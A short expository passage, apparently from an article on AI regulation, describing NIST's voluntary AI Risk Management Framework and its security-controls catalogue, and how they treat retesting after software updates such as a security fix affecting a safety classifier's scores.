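The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is also voluntary and similarly general. It recommends that organisations monitor an AI system and its components in use and plan how to manage changes, but it doesn't specify which updates need a new test.

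In its catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems, NIST tells organisations to test security updates for side effects before installing them. The rule covers software in general, but a change in a safety classifier's score after a PyTorch security fix would be such a side effect.
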